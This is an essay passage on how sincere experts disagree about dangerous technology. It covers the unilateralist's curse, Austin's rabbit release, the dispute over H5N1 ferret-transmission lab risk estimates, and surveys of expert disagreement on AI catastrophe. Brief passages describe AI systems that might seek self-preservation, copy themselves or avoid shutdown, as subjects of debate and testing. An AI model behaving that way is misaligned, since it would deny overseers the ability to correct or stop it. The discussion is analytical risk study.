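# Honest disagreement about dangerous technology, and how to act under it

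## The problem: sincere people, different estimates, one irreversible act

Honest disagreement is a difference in judgement between people who are informed, sincere and concerned for the common good. Most of it is harmless, but with a dangerous technology it can do damage, because a release, an experiment or a publication often needs only one willing party. Suppose ten laboratories each know how to make a virus spread more easily, and nine of them judge the method too dangerous to publish. The tenth is equally informed and concerned, but judges that publication will help vaccine makers more than it will help anyone else. It publishes, and the other nine cannot undo the publication. Philosophers call the general pattern the unilateralist's curse. When each party acts on its own estimate of an action's value, the action happens too often, or too seldom if each party can block it.

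### Thomas Austin's rabbits

A case from 1859 shows the pattern without any advanced technology. Thomas Austin, a wealthy English settler, wanted rabbits to hunt on his estate at Barwon Park in Victoria, so he asked his family in Somerset to send some. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, trace the shipment: Austin's brother James sent a mix of wild and domestic rabbits in October, and 24 reached Melbourne on Christmas Day. The National Museum of Australia, in *Rabbits introduced*, puts the number he released at 13, all wild. Within three years the estate had thousands. In 1865 Austin told a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 on his own land, and he meant it as praise for how well English rabbits breed. By 1880 rabbits had crossed the Murray River into New South Wales, and in 1894 they reached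 Western Australia. They advanced at about 100 kilometres a year, the fastest spread on record for an introduced mammal.

Australians have been trying to undo the release ever since. By the museum's estimate, their fences totalled some 320,000 kilometres at the peak. The most famous ran for 3,256 kilometres across Western Australia, but rabbits had entered the state before builders finished it in 1907. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus, which mosquitoes carry and which is lethal to rabbits. It cut numbers by more than 90 per cent, but two years later the microbiologist Frank Fenner showed that rabbits were evolving resistance, as *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* recounts. A second virus followed in 1995, and rabbits developed resistance to that too. At least 150 million feral rabbits now live in Australia. According to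 *The impact of integrating rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (K5) release*, they affect 322 threatened species and cost agriculture more than A$200 million a year.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use Austin as an example of a single party's decision that clearly turned out badly. They point out that many people could have brought in wild rabbits, and it took only one who foresaw no trouble. They report Austin as saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their source is a 2007 *National Geographic* article, so the remark is weak evidence of what he believed in 1859. It does fit his conduct, since he would hardly have boasted about the numbers if he had feared a plague.

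Many other people could have done what Austin did. Peacock and Abbott (2013), in *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions*, collected nearly 300 records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing rabbits between 1788 and 1900, more than 90 of them from before Austin's release. A hotel in Adelaide advertised 100 rabbits for sale in January 1841, according to the State Library of South Australia. Another landowner, Thomas Holt, imported rabbits for sport, according to a history page of the Australian National University.

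The same records show that some of these people did let their rabbits go. At least 30 per cent of the importations before 1859 ended in a release into the wild, and on the mainland the rabbits mostly died out or stayed where they were. Austin was therefore not the only optimist, and his optimism was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight, because earlier releases had done little damage. Peacock and Abbott say that quolls, small native predators, killed off the early arrivals, while Alves and colleagues put more weight on ancestry. They sequenced DNA from 187 rabbits and found that 57 of the 62 from mainland Australia belonged to one closely related group, with roots in the south-west of England. The earlier imports were mostly domestic stock, while Austin's rabbits had wild forebears and probably coped better in the open. Peacock and Abbott had argued for several points of origin, with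 Barwon Park as a leading one, and Alves and colleagues concede that finer sampling would probably turn up more local populations. The genetic evidence for one main source is still strong, but nobody could have had it in 1859.

Moving animals and plants to new countries, or "acclimatisation", was a respectable scientific cause in the colonies in Austin's day, so he was not defying the experts. The cause reached its height there in the early 1860s. In *‘The Menace of Acclimatization’*, a history that concentrates on birds, Farley finds that Australian naturalists did not consistently oppose the practice until the second half of the 1930s.

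### What honest disagreement is, and what it is not

People may go ahead with something dangerous for reasons that have little to do with honest disagreement. Some are malicious. A person who spreads a disease in order to kill agrees that the act will do harm, and wants the harm. Others have a conflict of interest, as when a company stands to profit from a release that it suspects will leave the world worse off. Some are careless and have hardly estimated the danger at all. Others have made an estimate in good faith, but without knowing an established fact that somebody could quickly have told them.

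The distinctions matter because each of these faults has a familiar remedy. Societies punish malice, make people declare their interests, hold the careless liable and inform the ignorant. These remedies do little when two people know the same things, want the same outcome and still judge the danger differently. Bostrom and colleagues stress that in the curse as they describe it, everyone acts for the common good and the parties differ only over what it requires.

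In one of their invented cases, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne variant of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help somebody build a terrible weapon, but it could also help others prepare a defence. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One member disagrees and mentions the work at a conference, and the details soon become common knowledge. He has the same data as his colleagues but weighs the two possibilities differently, and he need not be vain or reckless to do so.

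Real cases, including Austin's, are seldom so clean. He wanted the hunting for himself, so private interest played a part. He also seems not to have known, or not to have considered, what rabbits had done elsewhere. In the fifteenth century, rabbits forced settlers to abandon Porto Santo, an island near Madeira. A Portuguese historian traced the infestation to a single pregnant doe. Some fifteen centuries earlier, the geographer Strabo had described a plague of rabbits in the Balearic Islands. These facts were on record, but it is unclear whether a sheep farmer in Victoria could reasonably have come across them.

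Motives and judgements are also hard to separate within one person. Someone who stands to gain from an action tends to find reassuring evidence more convincing, and may sincerely believe the conclusion he reaches. In a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) make the related point that self-interested people can harm others because their interests differ from everyone else's, but can also overestimate how much an action will benefit them.

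So it is often more useful to ask how much of a dispute is honest disagreement than whether all of it is. A rough test is to ask whether the parties would still differ if nobody stood to gain and everybody had the same facts. In Austin's case the answer is uncertain. His contemporaries thought well of acclimatisation, so a neighbour with no interest in shooting might well have approved of releasing the rabbits too.

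### Acting alone and blocking alone

An initiative is any action open to several parties whose effects fall on many others, such as releasing an organism, running a risky experiment or publishing a method. One technology can give rise to several initiatives. Gene drives, for example, make nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit an altered gene, where ordinarily about half would. They might make mosquitoes unable to spread malaria, but they might also damage genetic diversity or be used for sabotage. One laboratory could release an altered mosquito while another published the instructions for making it, and scientists disagree about the benefits and risks of both initiatives.

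In a unilateralist situation, each of several parties can carry out or block an initiative whatever the others think. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a future in which any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by emitting fine particles called sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth expects it to do more good than harm and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost one degree. One party in favour is enough, however many are against. The parties may not know who the others are. A researcher who stumbles on a dangerous result often cannot tell how many laboratories have already found it and kept quiet.

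The same difficulty arises in reverse when one party can block an initiative alone, as with a veto. This is called spoiling. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world will weep for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr remains in the underworld. Committees that need every member present and treaties that need every signatory to ratify are open to spoiling. When many parties each hold a veto, the most pessimistic of them decides for all, and good proposals fail too often.

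Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto any resolution on a matter of substance. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft that condemned Israeli settlements in Palestinian territory, arguing that the resolution would get in the way of peace talks. The veto may have reflected a sincere estimate of what would bring peace, alliance and national interest, or some of each. We can't tell which from the vote alone, so vetoes, like releases, have to be treated as a mix of sincere judgments and self-interested ones.

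### When disagreement becomes dangerous

A difference of opinion becomes hazardous when several parties can act, the effects fall on everyone, and there is little chance of reversing them.

If only one party can act, it may still be wrong, but the decision depends on a single judgment. The more parties there are, the more likely it is that at least one will have an estimate optimistic enough to go ahead, even if all of them are equally careful. The party that goes ahead will tend to be the one with the most optimistic estimate.

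Shared effects matter because one person's misjudgment can harm others. An investor who is too hopeful about a company loses his own money, but Austin's misjudgment harmed his neighbours. In the early 1880s, according to the Australian National University, the pastoralist James Cudmore reported that a plague of rabbits had cut his wool clip by 80 per cent. He had had no say in what Austin did at Barwon Park.

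Irreversibility is a matter of degree. At the extreme, nobody can restore the earlier state. Information that has spread widely is close to that extreme, since nobody can make its readers forget it. More often, someone could undo the act in principle, but only with far more effort than the act itself took. The release of two dozen rabbits at Barwon Park was followed by a century of attempts to control their descendants with fences and viruses. Reversal may still be easy for a short period, but that helps only if somebody recognises the harm in time. A determined effort around Barwon Park in the early 1860s might conceivably have worked, but the man best placed to order it thought things were going well.

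The problem is milder when an action can be reversed, but it remains. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people still waste resources on undoing mistakes, that the damage may come before anyone notices it, and that parties who disagree can end up repeatedly doing and undoing the same thing. Blocking is often easier to reverse than acting, since a proposal that fails this year can come back the next, although the delay may itself do harm.

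All three conditions can hold when very little is at stake. A sports team plans a surprise party for its coach, and one player decides it would be more fun to tell him. Any player could have told him, the whole team loses the surprise, and the coach cannot unlearn it. Bostrom and colleagues put this case beside that of the airborne virus because the two have the same structure. The structure is worth worrying about when the possible loss is large.

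### Where the idea comes from

The reasoning comes from the study of auctions. Suppose several dealers bid for a painting that each plans to resell. None knows what it will fetch, so each makes an estimate, some too high and some too low. The dealer with the highest estimate tends to win. If the estimates are about right on average, the winner has probably overestimated the painting's value and paid too much, and this risk grows with the number of bidders. Economists call this the winner's curse. It can happen even when no bidder is foolish or biased, because the auction selects the most optimistic one.

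Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford extended the idea from private purchases to decisions about the common good. Armstrong was already using the name there in 2012, in a technical report on how identical agents should behave when they face "the Unilateralist's curse". The working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas followed in 2013 and the published article in 2016, with much the same argument and a wider range of cases, including gene drives, journalists who hold sensitive information and the Security Council vetoes. Unlike a dealer who overbids in pursuit of profit and bears the loss himself, a party that misjudges an initiative may have wanted nothing for itself, and everyone bears the loss.

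Both papers contain a simple mathematical model of the curse and a proposed remedy, the principle of conformity. Under this principle, parties in a unilateralist situation reduce how often they act or block alone by just enough to remove the curse. Anyone who recognises such a situation has four broad options: consult the others before acting, correct their own judgement in light of the disagreement, leave the decision to a group or an institution, or hold back even though somebody else may go ahead.

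## Why well-informed people estimate the same danger differently

Which of these four options makes sense depends partly on why the parties disagree. People who have read the same papers often estimate the chance of a rare catastrophe differently, because the evidence does not settle which past cases to count, how far to trust a long chain of reasoning, or what would count as the catastrophe. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that ideal reasoners cannot knowingly disagree if they share a prior (the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing the evidence in question), but people who argue about a new technology seldom share one.

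### Few past cases, and a choice of which to count

Car insurers can estimate risk by counting millions of past accidents. Nobody can do that for a pandemic started by an engineered virus, so anyone estimating that risk has to use figures from related events, or break the event into steps and estimate each one.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986. The engineers, like people who worry about AI, had no large trials to draw on. Risk managers commonly work with imprecise, contested probabilities that come from experts' judgement. A lack of statistics is therefore not a good reason to ignore a danger, since doing nothing is also a choice. But relying on judgement also means that two careful people can start from the same evidence and reach very different estimates.

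People who borrow figures from other cases have to decide which cases are similar enough. Suppose someone wants to know how often workers in a particular virus laboratory will infect themselves by accident. She could count infections in all high-security laboratories, only in those that handle viruses, or only in those with the same equipment. A narrower group resembles the laboratory more closely but contains fewer cases. The closest match is the laboratory's own history, which may be just a few years without an accident. No rule of statistics determines how narrow the group should be, and the choice can change the estimate enormously.

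### Two estimates of the risk from one kind of experiment

In 2012 two research groups reported that they had made H5N1, a bird flu virus, transmissible between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led one of the groups. The papers appeared only after an official review in the United States. H5N1 seldom infects people, but close to 60 per cent of those with recorded infections have died. Some scientists thought the experiments would help the world prepare for a pandemic, while others thought an accident could start one.

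In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for research intended to create potential pandemic pathogens so that the risks could be properly assessed. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause. To show how an assessment might work, they made a rough calculation, multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads out of control.

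One estimate of the chance that a laboratory's research will start a pandemic multiplies the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that it then spreads uncontrollably. The chance of infection comes from US reports on accidents with the most strictly regulated pathogens. These listed four infections over about 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. The chance of uncontrolled spread, 5 to 60 per cent, comes from simple models. The result is about a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year, or one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years.

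They then estimated the deaths. If a pandemic infected 24 to 38 per cent of seven billion people and killed 1 to 60 per cent of those infected, it would kill between about 17 million and 1.6 billion. (The paper prints 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not quite match its own inputs.)

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative. They said it might be too high, because most of this work takes place in laboratories with better safeguards than the standard ones, or too low, because they had to divide the infections at level 3 by the number of laboratories at all levels, since nobody had published separate totals.

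A second set of records, from the laboratories of a US government institute between 1982 and 2003, showed about one infection a year for every hundred full-time workers. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have an infection about every ten years, fifty times as often as the first set of records implies. The choice of comparison class had therefore changed the estimate by a factor of fifty before anyone disputed it.

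Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied with an estimate for his own laboratory, to which ten people had access. He expected an infection there to spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million, although both start from the same US accident reports and follow the same two steps. Fouchier made eight changes to the inputs, and their effects multiplied together account for roughly the whole difference.

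| Change made by Fouchier | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses: fewer than one, where the reports list four infections of all kinds | 4 | US accident reports |
| Counts ten workers, where the average laboratory had about 34 | 3.4 | US accident reports and his own staff numbers |
| Allows for airtight cabinets, protective clothing, training and working in pairs | 10 | His assumption |
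| Allows for vaccination of staff | 3 | 65 per cent effectiveness in healthy adults |
| Allows for antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | About 80 per cent effectiveness in earlier studies |
| Assumes that a vaccinated and treated worker sheds less virus | 100 | His assumption, with reference to earlier studies |
| Allows for quarantine | 100 | Contacts fall from about 100 to one or none |
| Assumes that the virus spreads less well in people than a pandemic strain | 2 | His assumption, from results in ferrets |

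The first five changes lower the chance that a worker catches the virus by a factor of about 2,000. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, pointed out this part of the gap. Fouchier's estimate is one infection in a million laboratory-years, while the US statistics give two in a thousand. The last three changes lower the chance that the infection spreads by a factor of 20,000. Three of the eight changes (the general safeguards, the reduced shedding and the quarantine) together account for a factor of 100,000, and none of the three is a measurement of what happens when a worker in such a laboratory is exposed.

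### Which inputs hold up

In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) went through Fouchier's changes one at a time. They began with the absence of viral infections from the US reports, which is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true rate is p per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing no infections in n laboratory-years is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn reaches 3. Seeing no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 0.15 per cent, not much lower than the 0.2 per cent they had used. Accidental infections had also occurred in laboratories in several other countries, and many infections go unreported.

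They called the factor of ten for general safeguards arbitrary, though they agreed that an assessor should make some allowance. Fouchier himself had said that nobody knew how large the safeguards' effect was. Fouchier (2015), *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, complained that Klotz gave no scientific justification for how the safeguards should change the numbers, and called this "the key challenge in this debate". He had a point, because using the national average for an unusually well-equipped laboratory assumes that its extra safeguards achieve nothing, and there is no evidence for that either.

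The record of Fouchier's laboratory is only weak evidence of how high the risk is. He noted that a decade of transmission studies with flu viruses had produced no recorded infections, but at an infection rate of 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of seeing no infections in even a hundred laboratory-years is more than 80 per cent.

Lipsitch and Inglesby accused Fouchier of counting the protection from vaccines and drugs twice. Many of the workers in the US reports were already vaccinated or received prompt treatment, so the 0.2 per cent infection rate already largely reflects these measures. They also thought that treatment and vaccination would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, whereas he had assumed a hundred times.

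Their most damaging objection is that quarantine and treatment can't help if nobody notices the infection. *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research* (Rozell, 2015) cites an estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of escapes would go undetected. Even at the lower figure, one infection in twenty goes unnoticed, so quarantine and treatment can reduce the chance of spread by a factor of twenty at most, however well they work in the other nineteen cases. Fouchier had allowed a factor of 10,000 for quarantine and reduced shedding together. Correcting this alone raises his estimate by a factor of about 500, apart from a small allowance for the vaccine, which protects a worker even if nobody notices the infection.

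A mistake in one laboratory can also cause an accident in another. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless or uncontaminated. The first laboratory's safety cabinets and training could not protect the people who received the material.

Estimates of the danger also depend on whether the altered viruses would spread in people at all. Fouchier argued that they were adapted to ferrets and would probably spread less well in humans. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that researchers had used ferrets because ferrets are informative about humans, and that Fouchier had earlier described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Later in 2015, Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues tested the link in *Mapping influenza transmission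 in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, using 240 estimates of how readily flu viruses spread in the two species. Across subtypes of the virus, the share of exposed ferrets that became infected explained 66 per cent of the variation in the same figure for humans. Results in ferrets therefore carry over to humans to a considerable extent, but a comparison of subtypes cannot show how one altered strain would behave.

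The two sides also disagreed about the death toll. Fouchier pointed out that mild cases of H5N1 often go unrecorded, so the virus may kill far fewer than 60 per cent of the people it infects. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that other experts had refuted the main study behind this claim, though they still considered the question open.

Interests may have played some part. Fouchier declared that he worked in the field, received funding for it and was an inventor on a patent related to flu viruses, while his critics had already argued publicly against the experiments. But the gap can be explained without those interests, since anyone who accepted his eight changes would get his answer. Once we allow for unnoticed infections, his figure of 33 billion years is not credible. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure is probably too high for a laboratory as careful as Fouchier's, but the accident records are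 too thin to show by how much. According to the 2023 editorial *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, scientists never resolved the controversy, and it flared up again during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Different weights on benefit and harm

Even if both sides had agreed on the risk, they might have disagreed about whether to run the experiments. Fouchier compared the experiments' risk with that of natural pandemics. Flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the past century, so he reckoned that the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, and that research that helps predict or prevent it could save many lives. Lipsitch and Inglesby compared the experiments with other uses of the same money, such as safer flu research, new treatments or better surveillance. A small added risk may be worth taking if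 it reduces a much larger one, but not if a safer project would reduce the larger risk just as much.

This is close to a principle that Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, took from the Nuremberg Code, the post-war rules for experiments on people. The principle is that a study that endangers human life should go ahead only if its humanitarian benefits offset the risk and could not be achieved more safely. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a survey of the ethics, reports that Lipsitch and his co-authors accept that the code covers research on human subjects but think the reasons behind it apply to risky research in general.

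An estimate of harm can also change the estimate of benefit. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only a quarter of the viruses that spread in ferrets in an experiment would be dangerous to people. That divides the risk by four, but public health officials who used the results to identify threatening viruses in nature would be wrong three times out of four. Someone who says the viruses are probably harmless to humans therefore has to lower both estimates. Fouchier disagreed because he thought the experiments would still teach scientists how flu travels through the air.

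The two sides also had to make sure they were discussing the same experiments. Lipsitch and Inglesby avoided the usual term, "gain-of-function research", because scientists also use it for work that has nothing to do with pandemics. A virologist who defends "gain of function" and a critic who attacks it may have different experiments in mind.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

The problem with undetected infections is an instance of a more general one, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) describe in *Probing the Improbable*. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result assumes that the argument behind it is sound. That argument may fail because the theory is mistaken, the expert has modelled the problem badly, or there is an arithmetic error. For very small risks, the chance that the argument is wrong can matter more than the calculated probability.

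Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The overall risk is the sum of two terms: the risk if the expert's argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound, and the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose an expert estimates the risk at one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's estimate.

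Refining the calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion would not help, because nearly all of the total comes from the second term. A separate argument for safety would help much more. If two arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws were unrelated, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in a million. Real arguments often share assumptions, though, so the gain is usually smaller.

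A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is therefore the estimate someone would make without having heard the argument, and it depends on their choice of comparison class and prior. Two people may check the same proof of safety, agree that it is probably sound and still give different overall estimates because they disagree about how likely disaster is if the proof fails.

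Ord and his colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. Before this particle accelerator near Geneva started up in 2008, critics feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing higher-energy collisions on the Earth and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them. The physicists never published odds for such a disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

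The 10⁻⁴⁰ figure that Mangano mentioned may be a reasonable estimate of the risk if the physics is right, but not of the total risk. The total also includes the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the risk if it is, and that product would have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰ too. Nobody has grounds to claim an error rate anywhere near that low, since even someone who had checked one scientific argument every second since the universe began would have checked fewer than 10¹⁸ of them. Suppose the cosmic-ray argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the risk would then be one in a million. The total risk would be about one in a billion, which is still small but 31 orders of magnitude higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

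None of this shows that the collider was dangerous, and physicists had other reasons for confidence. Most theories do not predict that the machine could make black holes, and physicists generally expected that any it did make would evaporate at once. A physicist might therefore think the risk negligible even if the cosmic-ray argument failed, while a critic might say that nobody knew what would happen in that case. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this does not settle who was right, because someone who put the risk at one in a million would also have expected that.

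This kind of reasoning would rule out almost anything if pressed too far, since no safety argument is certain and anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to matter even if the chance of error is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses this worry, usually called "Pascal's mugging", and replies that it does not apply to AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. It does not apply to the flu experiments either. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that Fouchier's account of his safeguards is right, but would accept his critics' upper estimate of 0.1 per cent a year if he is wrong. Her overall estimate is about one in 100,000 a year, which is a hundred times lower than the critics' figure and more than 300,000 times higher than his.

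People differ by temperament in how much they trust long theoretical arguments for danger, and this difference is particularly important in the debate about AI. If a prediction of catastrophe depends on ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole chain has only about a 35 per cent chance of holding. Someone who distrusts such arguments will rely on experience instead, which may be reassuring. Someone who trusts them more will reply that a catastrophe could come about in other ways even if one step fails, and that experience is a poor guide to something that has never happened.

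### Unfamiliarity as an explanation

Estimates of the danger from AI vary as widely as those for ferret flu. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Field surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level, and found that their opinions tended to form two clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people could always switch off. Others expected advanced systems to act more like agents and develop a drive to preserve themselves.

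The two groups may partly be picturing different things. One respondent said people wrongly assume warnings about AI are only about today's language models. One person may imagine an improved version of existing software and another an independent agent, and both can be right about what they have in mind.

Field also suggests that some sceptics do not know the arguments. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

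The evidence that ignorance explains the dispute is weak. If it did, much of the dispute would not be honest disagreement in the sense used here, and more reading would resolve it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. It is also unclear which causes which, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field asked participants to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and none of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount.

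About 10 per cent of those invited to take the survey replied, and people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to do so. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the work. The answers still give reason not to treat the two camps as opposites. About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so a fair number must have agreed with both.

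### Eight weeks of argument about AI

A better test of the ignorance explanation is to bring informed people together and give them time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, did this in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger. The concerned group were all specialists in the subject. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were specialists.

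Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this narrowly as human extinction or a collapse that would keep the world's population or economy very low for at least a million years.

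The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 per cent at the start to 0.12 per cent at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because the danger had begun to attract attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

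The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's view, that could be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems (then called ARC Evals), or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if testers found such abilities, and the concerned group would worry less if they had not done so by 2030. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by roughly 5 per cent.

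The answer to a question can change one person's estimate a great deal without doing much to reduce the disagreement between two people. Take a participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that some reassuring event will happen by 2030. He will lower his estimate to 6.2 per cent if it happens and raise it to 29.7 per cent if it does not. But the event may not affect his opponent's estimate at all. The concerned group's most informative questions tended to be about research on making AI do what people intend, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

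Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. They disagreed much more about when AI would then displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

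When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being, the median estimates were close, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned. This suggests that the two groups disagree partly about timing and definitions, as well as about danger. But the organisers changed the period and the list of outcomes together, so the figures do not show how much each change narrowed the gap.

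The remaining disagreement seems to have come from different starting points. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans on new continents, which often drove large mammals extinct. Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither includes a case of people building something more intelligent than themselves. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

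People can disagree widely about how probable a danger is and much less about what to do. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. But people who agree that a danger is far too high can still decide differently about a particular initiative if one of them expects enough benefit from it.

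The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it cannot show what experts in general believe. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded it, and others in the effective altruism movement helped to find the concerned group. Because nearly all the sceptics were general forecasters and all the concerned were specialists, nobody can tell whether they differed because of their expertise, their social circles or their habits of thought. Participants themselves regarded a peer's change of mind as highly informative. The forecasts also date from spring 2023, and AI has changed greatly since. They remain interesting because informed people hardly changed their forecasts over eight weeks of discussion.

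### Facts, causes and values

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what guests said about the risks of AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews. It uses several language models to break the guests' arguments into conclusions and premises, and to sort the premises into five kinds: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. It then compares optimistic with pessimistic arguments and identifies where they conflict.

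For existential risk, the study compared over 9,000 pairs of arguments and found contradictions in about 7,500. Many of these conflicts followed from deeper ones, so the root conflicts are the most informative. Claims about causes made up 40 per cent of the root conflicts but only 29 per cent of the premises, and forecasts made up 26 per cent of the root conflicts but only 11 per cent of the premises. Claims about current facts made up 39 per cent of the premises but only 19 per cent of the root conflicts. Values accounted for only 11 per cent of the root conflicts.

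LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how dangerous it will become. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many well-behaved systems could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks there would be no second chance after a failure.

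Disputes about artificial companions had a different pattern. Guests often disagreed about what counts as a real relationship and whether it matters if one party is a machine. A third of the conflicts were about values, but the sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. So people who agree about what a technology will do may still disagree about whether it does harm.

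One podcast is a narrow sample, and its guests are mostly people who enjoy talking about science and technology. The reasons they give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. The results also depend on language models sorting the premises correctly, including many that speakers left unstated. Two human reviewers checked whether 200 arguments had been extracted accurately and had no reservations about 196 of them, but it is harder to judge whether a conflict is about causes or about values. The main result is more credible because the adversarial collaboration, which used a quite different method, also found different expectations about the future.

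Koçak and colleagues conclude that disputes over forecasts can shrink as evidence comes in and that research can narrow disputes over causes, but that disputes over values need negotiation. If an initiative is irreversible, though, the most decisive evidence may come only after somebody has gone ahead with it, and until then each party has to act on an estimate that equally careful people reject.

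## How separate judgements make harmful action too likely

When several parties can each act on such an estimate, the danger depends on how many there are and how widely their estimates differ.

### The calculation

Bostrom and colleagues suppose that an initiative has a true value V for the world, positive if it would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm. Each of N parties estimates V with a random error and goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and each is as likely to make the estimate too low as too high.

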